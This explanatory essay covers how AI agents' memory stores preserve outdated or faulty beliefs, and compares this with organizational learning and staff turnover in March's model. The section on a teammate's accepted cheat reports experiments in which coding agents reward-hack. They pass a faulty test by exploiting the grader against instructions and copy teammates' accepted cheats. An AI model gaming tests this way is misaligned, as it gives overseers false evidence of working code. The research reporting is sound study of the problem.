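An operator who can't count on that can limit the age of the evidence instead. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) simulated a team that chose among three workflows in each of 48 rounds. The standard workflow had an error rate of 20%, and the broad one 16%. The specialized workflow had an error rate of 8% on half of the tasks and 46% on the other half, for an average of 27%. Each round, the team checked a sample of outputs from all three and used the workflow with the lowest estimated error rate.

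In a stable world, keeping all the evidence was better than starting afresh each round. Net value per task, after deducting errors and costs, was 0.480 with cumulative memory and 0.452 with a reset. A team that relies on a single round's small sample sometimes picks the wrong workflow by chance.

In another version, the specialized workflow improved just before round 25, to an 8% error rate on all tasks, and became the best choice.

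| Evidence the team used | Net value, all 48 rounds | Net value, last eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Current round only (reset) | 0.583 | 0.712 |
| Current round and the eight before it (window) | 0.576 | 0.722 |
| All rounds (cumulative) | 0.480 | 0.483 |

With cumulative memory, the team was still using the old workflow almost all the time at the end. Wang's error rates show why. By round 25, the team had 24 rounds of evidence that the specialized workflow failed on 46% of the harder tasks. To beat the broad workflow's 16%, its estimated error rate on those tasks had to fall below 24%. After n rounds of new evidence, the estimate is roughly

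(24 × 46% + n × 8%) / (24 + n)

which falls below 24% only when n is greater than 33, and the simulation had just 24 rounds left. With the eight-round window, six rounds of new evidence are enough.

The old evidence was all correct when the team collected it, but it outweighed the new evidence because there was more of it and each observation counted equally. With these error rates, the delay lasts about 1.4 times as long as the stable period before the change, so a team that had used the broad workflow successfully for 100 rounds would need nearly 140 more to give it up.

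The reset did slightly better than the window over the whole run because it adapted at once, but the window was doing better by the end. After a change, the window keeps the team on the wrong workflow for about five rounds and loses 0.23 per round. In quiet periods it earns roughly 0.01 to 0.03 more per round than the reset. By this rough calculation, the window is the better choice only if changes are at least 40 rounds apart, and perhaps more than 100.

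Wang chose the error rates, costs and timing of the change, so these thresholds apply only to the simulation. The benefit of forgetting also depended on how the team gathered evidence. Partway through a second simulation, AI reviewers became more likely to copy earlier judgments. When the team recorded the reviewers' private judgments as well as their public ones, cumulative memory and the eight-round window both scored 0.863.

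Whatever Wang's exact numbers, a longer memory averages out more chance variation but takes longer to reflect a change. An agent therefore needs a shorter memory when the world changes faster and a longer one when its evidence is noisier. Researchers on machine learning in changing environments have long handled this by giving older observations less weight, but *RegimeCouncil* (2026) points out that an agent's memory contains many facts, which may change separately or in groups.

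A single time limit for a whole store will therefore be wrong for many of its records. A supplier's tax number may stay the same for decades, while a price quote can be out of date within a month. An operator can set a sensible expiry date for quotes because they go out of date fairly predictably, but when the agent wrote its note, nobody could have predicted when the valve dispute would end.

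## How does one mistake become an agent's standing practice?

The purchasing agent's note was accurate when the agent wrote it. An agent can also store something that was wrong from the start, and its later behavior can preserve the error. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes a certain kind of request to another program always fails and, like the purchasing agent, never tests its belief again. An agent can also spread a mistake by copying it into new work.

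### Copying the nearest case

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output as well. They call this experience-following. They studied three agents, which mostly ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one planned short paths for a self-driving car, and one identified attacks on networks of connected devices. For each task, the software retrieved one to four similar cases and showed them to the model as examples. The researchers used a plagiarism detector to compare the health-records agent's new code with its old code.

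Similar questions usually have similar answers, so resemblance alone doesn't prove copying. Xiong and colleagues found better evidence in a test with the driving agent. They retrieved the same cases as before but replaced the agent's stored answers with correct ones. The agent did better with the corrected cases from the start. When the agent saved everything to the ordinary store, the gap widened as it added more of its own mistakes. They call this error propagation, in which the agent copies an error from an old case, stores the result, and later copies from that result.

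Each agent began with 100 or 180 stored cases. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right under different rules for what to add.

| Rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Add everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Add only what passes a check against the right answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |
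| The same check, plus deletion of cases with poor results | 42.65 | 51.81 | 67.67 |

Adding every case was worse than adding none for all three agents, though the network agent lost only a quarter of a point. The agents' own error rates probably explain part of the damage. The health-records agent was 13% accurate, so about seven in eight of the cases it added were wrong. An agent that is right 95% of the time would store far fewer errors, so these figures probably overstate the danger for today's leading models. But the tendency to follow similar cases also appeared with the larger GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

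The check against the right answer stood in for a careful human reviewer, whom few operators could afford for every task. When a language model did the reviewing instead, the driving agent did worse than if it had added nothing to its memory. An agent that grades its own work can also give wrong answers high scores and then reuse them as examples of success, according to *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026).

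The deletion rule removed a case after at least five retrievals if the tasks that used it had gone badly on average. This added about four points for the health-records and network agents and one for the driving agent. The deleted cases had mostly passed the check, so they weren't plain errors. They resembled new tasks but gave the agent little it could use. When a language model judged the results instead, deletion cut the network agent's accuracy from 60.67% to 53.08% because it sometimes removed good cases.

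Xiong and colleagues also tried removing cases that the agent had hardly used over a few hundred tasks. The health-records store shrank from 1,012 cases to 302 with no loss of accuracy. This supports decay by disuse, but a run of about 2,400 questions is weak evidence about events that happen once in five years.

### A lesson drawn from bad luck

An agent can also write a faulty lesson about a sound decision that turned out badly by chance. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested this with 256 invented tasks, each with two tools that did the same job. A log showed that the better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of past runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. In the latest run, an agent had chosen the better tool, but a temporary error had made the run fail. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and the log and chose a tool for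 the next run.

Given the lesson, the eleven models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time on average, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Most of the effect came from tasks where the log contained no statement that failures were independent, so one could reasonably suspect that the better tool had just broken.

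A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect. One possible reason is the instruction for writing lessons, which Nakayashiki took from a memory system called ReasoningBank. After a failure, the model has to work out why the run failed and how to prevent a repeat, which presupposes that somebody did something wrong. The rate fell from 11.6% to 3.1% with a single neutral instruction for successes and failures that also let the model recommend no change. But Nakayashiki didn't test whether this instruction also stops models from learning when a tool really has broken.

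### Why deleting the lesson does not end the error

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a faulty lesson can outlast its own deletion. They call the process error reproduction. In the purchasing agent's case it could run like this:

1. The agent stores a faulty lesson, "Do not order from this supplier."
2. Following the lesson, it rejects the supplier's cheap quote and buys valves elsewhere. The order goes through, and the store keeps the trajectory as a success.
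3. Months later, the agent reviews its trajectories to write new lessons. It finds thirty successful valve orders that passed over the cheapest quote, and infers the rule "For valves, avoid the cheapest quote."
4. The new rule shapes the next orders, which then become material for another review.

If the operator deletes only the original lesson, the rule about cheap quotes remains. If the operator deletes both, the thirty trajectories remain, and the next review may produce the rule again. The new rule doesn't include the supplier's name, so a search for that name wouldn't find it.

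Wang and colleagues express the risk in a single review as a product of three probabilities:

chance of storing a new faulty lesson by this route = q × α × η

Here q is the probability that the review draws on a trajectory the agent produced with a faulty lesson in view, α is the probability that the review then yields another faulty lesson, and η is the probability that the system stores that new lesson. If q is 0.5, α is 0.4 and η is 0.9, each review has an 18% chance of adding a faulty lesson this way. Deleting the original lesson doesn't immediately change q, because the old trajectories remain, and q falls only as the agent adds trajectories from tasks it did without the lesson in view. The operator could bring q to zero at once by excluding every affected trajectory, but would need provenance records showing which lessons the agent had in view during each task.

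In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write conclusions into a store from which nothing was deleted. The store usually ended up either mostly true or almost entirely false. When the researchers checked a fixed number of records against the truth, the timing of the checks mattered more than the proportion of records checked, which suggests that early correction matters. Admitting only records that agreed with the rest of the store backfired because it protected whichever falsehood was already in the majority.

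The direct evidence for error reproduction is still thin. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as harmful if tasks that retrieved it had a success rate at least five points lower than tasks that didn't. In most of six settings, lessons were more likely to be flagged if their source trajectories had involved a flagged lesson, by as much as 55 points. Difficult tasks could produce this association without any inherited error, because they lower the success rate of every lesson used on them. Wang and colleagues also don't report how many lessons were in each group.

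### Keeping the trajectories and discarding the lessons

One proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores trajectories and outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, the agent retrieves up to five similar trajectories, plus one success for contrast if it is studying failures. It can read them as they are, extract a pattern of actions from successes, turn successes into a broader plan, or turn failures into a list of things to avoid. It chooses among these mainly by how well each worked on similar tasks. After the task, it deletes the guidance and stores the new trajectory.

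Wang and colleagues tested the design on household chores, online shopping and school science experiments, all simulated in text (the benchmarks ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld). They used three open models and ran ten iterations of 50 training tasks, testing the agents on separate tasks after each iteration. They repeated the procedure with three random seeds. The table shows the agents' final success rates, in percent, averaged over the three benchmarks.

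| Model | No memory | Lessons only | Trajectories only | Lessons and trajectories | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 24.0 | 33.0 | 35.6 | 25.3 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 44.5 | 52.3 | 59.6 | 55.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 53.4 | 61.6 | 65.2 | 67.6 | 68.2 |

Anti-Persistence scored highest in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The two exceptions were both with Gemma. On the household chores, Reflexion, which stores an agent's written reflections on its attempts, scored 98.0%, compared with 97.3% for Anti-Persistence. On the science tasks, keeping both lessons and trajectories scored 56.3%, compared with 54.1% for Anti-Persistence.

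On average, every form of memory beat having none, so the results don't support running an agent without memory. They also suggest that stored lessons do less harm to a better model. Adding lessons to stored trajectories lowered Llama's score by 10 points and Qwen's by about 5, but raised Gemma's by 2. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but an operator using a much stronger model shouldn't expect a drop as large as Llama's.

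Anti-Persistence discards guidance and also picks its form to suit each task, so these comparisons measure both changes together. A separate test compared discarding the guidance with storing it for later. Discarding raised Llama's success by 28.0 points on household chores and 12.3 on shopping, and Qwen's by 3.3 and 6.7.

Discarding every lesson also means losing the good ones. In a test on 30 office-style tasks, Qwen succeeded 23% of the time without lessons, 40% with correct lessons and 20% with incorrect ones. That is about five more tasks with correct lessons and about one fewer with incorrect ones. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), agents that repaired a mistake and kept the resulting lesson solved 18.9% of their past mistakes on all three later encounters, compared with 9.7% for agents that only tried again.

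Errors can also return through the trajectories, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. This may be a serious weakness, because agents seem to follow trajectories more closely than lessons. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the stored experience of agents running on 13 models. Performance usually fell sharply when they removed or replaced the trajectories, but often changed little when they corrupted the lessons or replaced them with meaningless symbols.

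But some faulty lessons affect behavior. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to pay for a flight change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. After the payment fails, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try again. This lesson recommends a specific mistake, unlike many of the lessons in Zhao and colleagues' tests, which were too vague to guide an action.

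Zhu and colleagues picked retail tasks for which the search returned a lesson of this kind, and ran them 60 times under each of three conditions. With the faulty lesson in place, the agent repeated the error in 50% of runs. Removing the lesson lowered the rate to 30%, and correcting it lowered the rate to 20%. The model often made the mistake even without the faulty lesson, so correcting the lesson can prevent errors that removing it can't.

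Their own method checks lessons before storing them. Two models each attempt a task twice, a third compares the attempts and proposes lessons, and the first two must both approve a lesson before it is stored. In a sample of retail tasks, 5% of stored lessons presented an error as correct, compared with 11% for the best rival method and 22% for agents that reflected alone. The two reviewing models rejected 88% of incorrect lessons, but also 18% of correct ones. They only read the evidence, without testing the lessons, so a misconception they share would pass.

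### When a teammate's cheat is accepted

Agents that share records can also copy one another's mistakes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, with 20,111 agent sessions and six commercial models. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade code written to satisfy particular tests and required the agent to report a problem it couldn't solve as specified.

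When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. Before submitting, each agent could open a file with its teammates' code from the previous round. The grading software had labeled that code "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

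In the first round, when the file was empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents who had an empty file and did not read the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

Rejecting a cheat gave only weak protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats, 59 (34%) still cheated. In another experiment, a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater lowered copying from 96% to 68%. An honest teammate's warning worked much better if it came before any acceptance. After a warning about an unlabeled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% after the same warning about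 an accepted one.

Vaid showed agents identical code and changed only the label. They copied it far more often when it was labelled "accepted", so acceptance acted as a precedent. No person had decided to allow the cheat. The label came from software running a broken test. Agents also copied rejected cheats, which permission can't explain. Those cheats still gave them a method, because the code passed a test that no honest solution could pass.

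The effect varied by model. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw an accepted cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, also found that cheating spreads between agents, even from small open models to stronger closed ones. Vaid notes that in their tests Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5, so one model's good record may not carry over to another version or setting.

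Vaid's file resembles a small memory store, because each session read what earlier sessions had written. When the file presented a cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, agents also copied it, in 72 of 84 cases. But the file covered only the problem at hand, and Vaid found much weaker effects on new problems. Among agents that moved to a new problem within the same conversation, 70% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% after an empty file. The difference nearly disappeared, at 39% and 32%, when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next.

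These results leave open whether a single accepted cheat corrupts an agent's long-term memory, since written notes may omit the cheating code and its "accepted" label, which a store of full trajectories would keep. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems. He also didn't test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared file, instead of only labeling it, would stop other agents from copying it.

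## How does staff turnover help an organization change course?

Companies also pass on their practices, mistakes included, each time they train a recruit. But the recruit arrives without those practices and for a while does some things differently. A human buyer who had taken over the valve orders without hearing of the quarrel would probably have asked the supplier for a quote. Turnover, the replacement of staff by newcomers, can make a company lose know-how, as it did at Lockheed. Under some conditions it also lets the company correct a belief that all its long-serving staff share.

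Most explanations of how turnover helps an organization change course go back to *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, in which James March (1991) used a small computer simulation to study how an organization and its members learn from each other.

### March's model

Reality in March's model has 30 dimensions, each with a value of 1 or −1. They are like yes-or-no questions about the company's world, such as whether a certain supplier is reliable. Each of the 50 members answers every question with 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion). March draws these answers at random, so the average member starts with 10 right, 10 wrong and 10 blank.

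The company also has an organizational code, meaning its rules, procedures and accepted truths. The code covers the same 30 questions and starts out blank. Four probabilities then determine what happens in each period:

1. **Learning from the code (p₁).** Wherever the code has an opinion and a member's answer differs from it, the member adopts the code's answer with probability p₁. March calls this socialization.
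2. **Learning by the code (p₂).** Only members with more right answers than the code can influence it. If most of them disagree with the code on a question, the code switches to their answer with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ, where k is the number who disagree minus the number who don't.
3. **Turnover (p₃).** Each member leaves with probability p₃, and a newcomer with random answers takes the vacant place.
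4. **Change in the world (p₄).** Each dimension of reality flips with probability p₄, which turns right answers into wrong ones and wrong answers into right ones.

If p₂ is 0.5 and, among the members who outscore the code, three more disagree with it than agree, the code switches with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

Nobody in the model ever checks a belief against reality. Reality matters only because it determines which members outscore the code.

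### Why the learning stops

At first, knowledge rises because the code picks up answers from the best-informed members and everyone else copies the code. But members also copy its errors. Someone who is right where the code is wrong will eventually adopt the code's wrong answer, leaving one fewer person who could correct the code.

Eventually all 50 members hold the same beliefs as the code. No member's beliefs are then more accurate than the code's, so the code stops changing and any remaining errors are permanent.

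Fast socialization makes beliefs converge sooner. If p₁, the chance per period that a member replaces a deviating answer with the code's, is 0.9, a member gives up 99% of deviating answers within two periods. If p₁ is 0.1, about half survive six or seven periods, which gives the code time to adopt the good ones. In March's model, the final code was by far the most accurate when members learned slowly from the code and the code learned quickly from members. A mix of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. Before beliefs converged, the slow learners supplied most of the improvements and the fast learners got most of the benefit.

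A company in a stable world could live with a few permanent errors. In a changing world, a frozen code keeps getting worse. If c is the share of questions the code has right, its expected share one period later is

c′ = c(1 − p₄) + (1 − c)p₄

Subtracting one half, the score of a coin toss, from both sides gives

c′ − ½ = (1 − 2p₄)(c − ½)

March set p₄ at 0.02. The code's advantage over a coin toss therefore shrinks by a factor of 0.96 each period and halves in about 17 periods. For a code that froze with 24 right answers out of 30, the expected decline looks like this:

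| Periods since the code froze | Right answers out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 |
| 17 | 19.5 |
| 34 | 17.2 |
| 51 | 16.1 |
| 100 | 15.2 |

The decline levels off at 15 because changes in the world sometimes make an old error true.

March's simulation showed the same pattern. Each feature of the environment had a 2% chance of changing each period (p₄ = 0.02). Without turnover, the accuracy of the organization's shared beliefs rose to a moderate level, fell to chance and then varied randomly. When about five of the 50 members left each period (p₃ = 0.1), accuracy stayed at a moderate level.

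### What newcomers contribute

Newcomers know less than the people they replace. A recruit has about 10 right answers, while a long-serving member may have more than 20. March found that turnover consistently lowered members' average knowledge by a lot. The code improved anyway because it already contained what the old-timers knew, while newcomers' answers differed from it and were occasionally better.

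A newcomer with 10 right answers can improve a code that has 24, but only after learning from it. Suppose p₁ is 0.9. After one period, the newcomer has given up about 90% of the answers that differed from the code's, mostly for the better, but may still have kept a right answer to one of the six questions that the code has wrong. By March's rules, about one newcomer in 25 will then have more right answers than the code. If everyone else already agrees with the code, this newcomer is the only member it can learn from, and the code adopts the correction with probability p₂.

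If the code has only 18 right answers, the same calculation gives about one newcomer in eight. A worse code therefore gets corrected more often, which helps explain why turnover could hold the code's knowledge steady while the world kept changing.

Whether turnover helps also depends on the speed of socialization. March found that moderate turnover improved the code's knowledge after 20 periods when members learned quickly from the code, but that turnover lowered it when they learned slowly. Slow learners already keep plenty of variety in the organization, and many leave before they know enough to outscore the code. If p₁ and p₃ are both 0.1, the average member stays ten periods and in that time gives up only about 65% of the answers that differed from the code's.

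In March's model, recruits hold random beliefs, unlike real ones. He points out that a company that hires people who already think like its existing staff would get much less new variety from turnover. Members also have little reason to welcome their own replacement, because in a changing world each does best by staying while others come and go. March therefore expects people to seek secure posts for themselves and restrict them for everyone else.

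### Which of these results survive?

Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating agent-based models*, found differences between the model March described in his article and the program that produced his results. The article is also internally inconsistent. It defines knowledge as the share of right answers, so guessing should score one half, but it reports that knowledge fell to zero. Guessing would score zero if the measure subtracted wrong answers from right ones.

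Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, used such a score. March gave him the original code, and Rodan reproduced the 1991 results before extending the model. He ran it for 200 periods in both a stable and a changing world. In every case, some turnover was better than none, but too much was harmful. The best rate in the stable world was only about 1% per period.

The best turnover rate raised knowledge by an average of 8% in the stable world and 42% in the changing one. Without turnover, the organization in the changing world ended up with no knowledge, so the 42% must mean a gain of 42 points on a scale from 0 (guesswork) to 100 (perfect knowledge), or about 21 right answers out of 30.

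Rodan's results also qualify one of March's conclusions, which was based on the effect of turnover after 20 periods. Rodan found that the best turnover rate was about ten times higher with fast socialization than with slow, but above zero for both. Even an organization that socializes its members slowly can apparently benefit from a little turnover, given enough time.

Chanda, Ray and McKelvey (2018), in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, worked from March's text instead of his program. They confirmed that having more slow learners was better when members started with as many right answers as wrong ones. But when members started out badly misinformed, faster learning from the code worked better. The same should apply to turnover, because recruits who are wrong about nearly everything would rarely outscore the code.

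The pace of change also matters. March tried only one rate, 2% per period. *Chasing a Moving Target* (Posen and Levinthal, 2012) studied a wider range with a different model, in which an organization repeatedly chooses among ten options with unknown odds of success. At random moments, a shock resets the odds of about half the options. When shocks were rare, the organization did best by exploring somewhat more than in a stable world, in line with March's result. As shocks became more frequent, the best strategy was to explore less and rely more on existing knowledge, because new knowledge went out of date before the organization had gained enough from it to justify the search.

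The organization in Posen and Levinthal's model has no staff, so their result concerns exploration in general, but March's model has the same limit. A correction to the code stays right for an average of 50 periods when p₄ is 0.02 but only five when p₄ is 0.2, and the company loses experienced people to get the correction.

How much the company loses when people leave depends on how much of their knowledge is in the code. In *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model*, Miller, Zhao and Calantone (2006) let members learn directly from one another and made some knowledge tacit, meaning nobody can write it into the code. Lampela's (2019) student thesis, *Modelling Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, reviews extensions of March's model and reports that turnover did the most damage to this tacit knowledge, while the code preserved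 the rest. The damage was smaller when members learned a lot from their immediate neighbors, because they could pick up a colleague's tacit knowledge before the colleague left.

March's finding that learning stops once everyone agrees still holds, because it follows directly from his model's rules. His finding that modest turnover helps in a slowly changing world also holds, at least when recruits are right about as often as they are wrong. His specific rates have no practical use, because a period in the model could be a month or five years.

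### What happens in real organizations

Real companies with higher turnover tend to perform slightly worse. *Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance* (Park and Shaw, 2013) pooled 110 independent samples and found a correlation of −0.15 between turnover and performance. *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* (Hancock, Allen and colleagues, 2013) pooled 48 samples and found a correlation of −0.03. Turnover therefore accounts for about 2% of the differences in performance between organizations in the first analysis and about 0.1% in the second.

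Even this small effect may partly reflect people leaving companies that were already in trouble. Park and Shaw also found that the correlation varied with the kind of departure. It was −0.15 for people who quit and −0.17 for layoffs, but only −0.01 for dismissals, perhaps because replacing people who did their jobs badly roughly makes up for the disruption.

The best evidence that a departure can help comes from science. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened to research fields after a leading scientist died. The title alludes to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die.

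The study started with 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, roughly the top 5%, and identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. The median age at death was 61. About half died after a long illness, and 41% died suddenly.

Azoulay and colleagues defined each star's subfields by starting with the articles the star had published as last author, the usual position for the head of a laboratory, in the five years before death. An algorithm found articles on similar topics by comparing titles, abstracts and subject keywords. It ignored citations and co-authorship, so a subfield could include people who had never worked with the star. The researchers matched these subfields with similar ones whose star had lived, and compared how publications and funding changed in each group.

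After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published less in the star's subfield. Scientists who had never collaborated with the star published 8.6% more there on average, according to Azoulay and colleagues' working paper. These additional articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. They came mostly from people who had worked in other fields, and they drew on a different body of earlier research. Competitors already in the subfield did not take over its leadership.

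This is strong evidence by the standards of the subject, because death, unlike resignation, seldom results from the state of the field. But unlike an organization, a research field has no manager or payroll, and anybody can enter it by publishing. The death of a leading researcher is also very different from the departure of a clerk. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the findings even to sciences such as particle physics, where a few large teams do most of the work.

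The two bodies of evidence are compatible, mainly because they measure different things. The meta-analyses mostly cover ordinary staff and compare how well organizations do their existing work. Azoulay and colleagues studied a few unusually influential people and asked whether others took the field in new directions after those people died. They also found that the stars' collaborators published less after the deaths, so counting only the collaborators' articles would have made the deaths look purely harmful.

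In March's model, turnover also lowers the members' average knowledge at once, while the code improves later and only in some conditions. A company that compares this year's departures with this year's profits will therefore mostly measure the loss. Many companies may also have more turnover than is best for them, especially if their environment changes slowly. Turnover could still help at low rates even if its average correlation with performance is negative, but the benefit in March's model doesn't mean that a company should encourage people to leave.

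### Forgetting, new ideas or a change of power?

A new buyer at the manufacturer might call the blacklisted supplier for three different reasons. The buyer may never have heard of the quarrel, in which case forgetting explains the call. Or the buyer may have ordered valves from the supplier in a previous job and know that they are now good, in which case the explanation is a new idea. Or several colleagues may have known this for years, but nobody wanted to raise it with the old buyer, who took the quarrel personally. In that case, the explanation is a change of power.

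Yan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manage Individual Forgetting*, studied forgetting alone by adding it to a version of March's model without turnover. In each period, members lost each of their beliefs with a fixed probability, set between 0 and 20%, and were left with no opinion. When members also learned from the code, a little forgetting improved the code, but more made it worse. Members' average knowledge fell as forgetting increased. Yan and colleagues attribute the improvement to diversity, because members who forget take longer to agree, which gives the code more time to pick up good answers that only a few hold.

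But forgetting in this model only leaves a blank. If the world changes after everyone has agreed, erasing the old belief doesn't supply the new one, and the members will relearn the old one from the code. March's newcomers arrive with no opinion on a third of the questions and random opinions on the rest, and the code needs those random opinions to learn the new answers.

Rodan found that existing members can supply new opinions too. In some of his simulations nobody left, but members occasionally replaced one of their beliefs with a random one. This sustained learning in a changing world, as long as members could experiment on any question. The experiments had no noticeable effect when socialization was fast and members could experiment only on questions where the code had no position. Under that rule, members could not test the company's settled beliefs, some of which had gone out of date.

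Dividing the organization also preserved variety in a simulation by Fang, Lee and Schilling, which Lampela describes. Small teams with few links to one another did better in the long run than a fully connected organization because popular ideas took longer to reach everyone. If turnover helped only by bringing in new ideas, a company could get much of the benefit in these ways without losing anyone.

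Ignorance can also help people come up with new ideas. March quotes Michael Polanyi, who worked in physics before he became known as a philosopher. Polanyi thought he would never have conceived one of his theories if he had known more about the major developments in physics at the time. He had not heard the powerful but mistaken objections to it. A newcomer to a company may likewise try something because they haven't yet heard the objections to it.

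In March's model, a member's influence depends only on how many right answers they have, so the model explains little about power. Rodan modified it so that the longest-serving members sometimes shaped the code, regardless of how much they knew. This did little harm in a stable world, where longer-serving members also tended to know more. In a changing world, the organization learned less the more often seniority decided who shaped the code, and it learned nothing when only seniority counted.

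Rodan also varied how far back the organization looked when it chose the best performers. Judging members on recent results worked better than judging them on their whole careers, particularly when the world changed quickly. When old results counted as much as new ones, the organization again learned nothing. Everyone kept their job in this test, and the organization gained from giving old records less weight, much as Wang's simulated team gained from ignoring evidence more than eight rounds old.

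The deaths of star scientists provide the most direct evidence for power, because very little else changed. Their articles stayed in the libraries, so none of their published work was lost. The outsiders were already working elsewhere, with their own skills and ideas. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their influence over funding or journals to keep others out. The prospect of challenging a star seems to have been enough to deter outsiders, and most new entry occurred in fields that had lost an especially accomplished one.

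However, a leader's departure doesn't always open a field to outsiders. Fewer outsiders entered when the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or journals. Entry also appeared to be lower where the collaborators formed a tight network or the field had settled on a narrow set of methods. Similarly, replacing the manufacturer's old buyer would change little if it was the head of purchasing who had insisted on the blacklist.

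Ordinary turnover may not replace such people. *Managerial Turnover in a Changing World*, a theoretical economics paper, models a company whose managers become more or less productive over time and know more about this than their employer does. The company profits most by demanding less of managers the longer they have served. As a result, it keeps long-serving managers even when replacing them would be more efficient.

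## Would an organization run by persistent agents still be able to change course?

Even a manager whom nobody dares to replace eventually retires, but a persistent agent never has to. Suppose the manufacturer now runs purchasing, quality control, scheduling and accounts with fifty agents that use the same model and share one memory store. Every agent can read the note about the quarrel, so no new buyer will ever take over the valve orders without having heard of it.

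### The argument from missing newcomers

The worry about such a company rests on four premises:

1. An organization whose beliefs have settled needs members who disagree with them, and are sometimes right, to correct its mistakes.
2. Agents do not retire, so no vacancies open up.
3. Copies of one model share its beliefs, so adding agents adds little disagreement.
4. A new agent reads the same memory store as the others before it acts.

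If all four hold, the newcomers who disagree disappear, and the company keeps whatever mistakes it had when its beliefs settled.

The premise about disagreement comes from March's simulation, in which nobody checks a belief against reality. Real agents often can, as when an agent tries a tool, fails, and so has evidence against its own record without a newcomer's help. The premise is therefore too strong for work with quick feedback. It holds better when a belief prevents its own testing, as with the ban on this supplier.

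A rough calculation shows how much copying could matter. In March's model, a recruit has a one-in-three chance of being right about any given question. If the company is wrong about something and hires fifty independent recruits, about 17 of them will be right, and the chance that none is right is about one in 600 million. If it instead installs fifty identical copies of one recruit, the chance that none is right is two in three. March noted that recruits who think like the existing staff add little variety.

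Copies of a real model behave slightly differently, because their outputs vary at random and their tasks differ. But Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect copied agents to make correlated mistakes that do not average out across a company. They also point out that a company can copy an improvement to all its agents, so once somebody had found a correction, it would spread as fast as an error.

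There are four common replies to the worry: operators replace their models every few months, they can rewrite an agent's instructions in a day, agents need not have careers to defend, and an operator who wants disagreement can introduce it on purpose.

### Is a new model with an old memory a newcomer?

A memory store may build up over years while the models that use it change much sooner, so a new model often inherits an old store, as Goyal and Ray (2026) observe in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* Whether the new model behaves like a newcomer to the organization depends on how strongly the old records steer it.

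In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing models partway through a series of linked tasks, such as purchases that depended on earlier ones. One model did the first quarter, half or three quarters of the series. A second model then read the history and completed the rest.

The second model began to behave like the first. In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentions the budget and verifies its work more often than the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. After inheriting the small model's history, it did both barely more often than the small model. Likewise, the small model searched more carefully after reading the large one's history.

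The table gives the percentage of the remaining tasks that the second model completed, averaged over shopping, travel planning and web search.

| First model → second model | With the full history | With summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B → Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B → DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38.6 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B → Qwen3.5-4B | 28.6 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash → Qwen3.5-4B | 28.2 | 16.9 |

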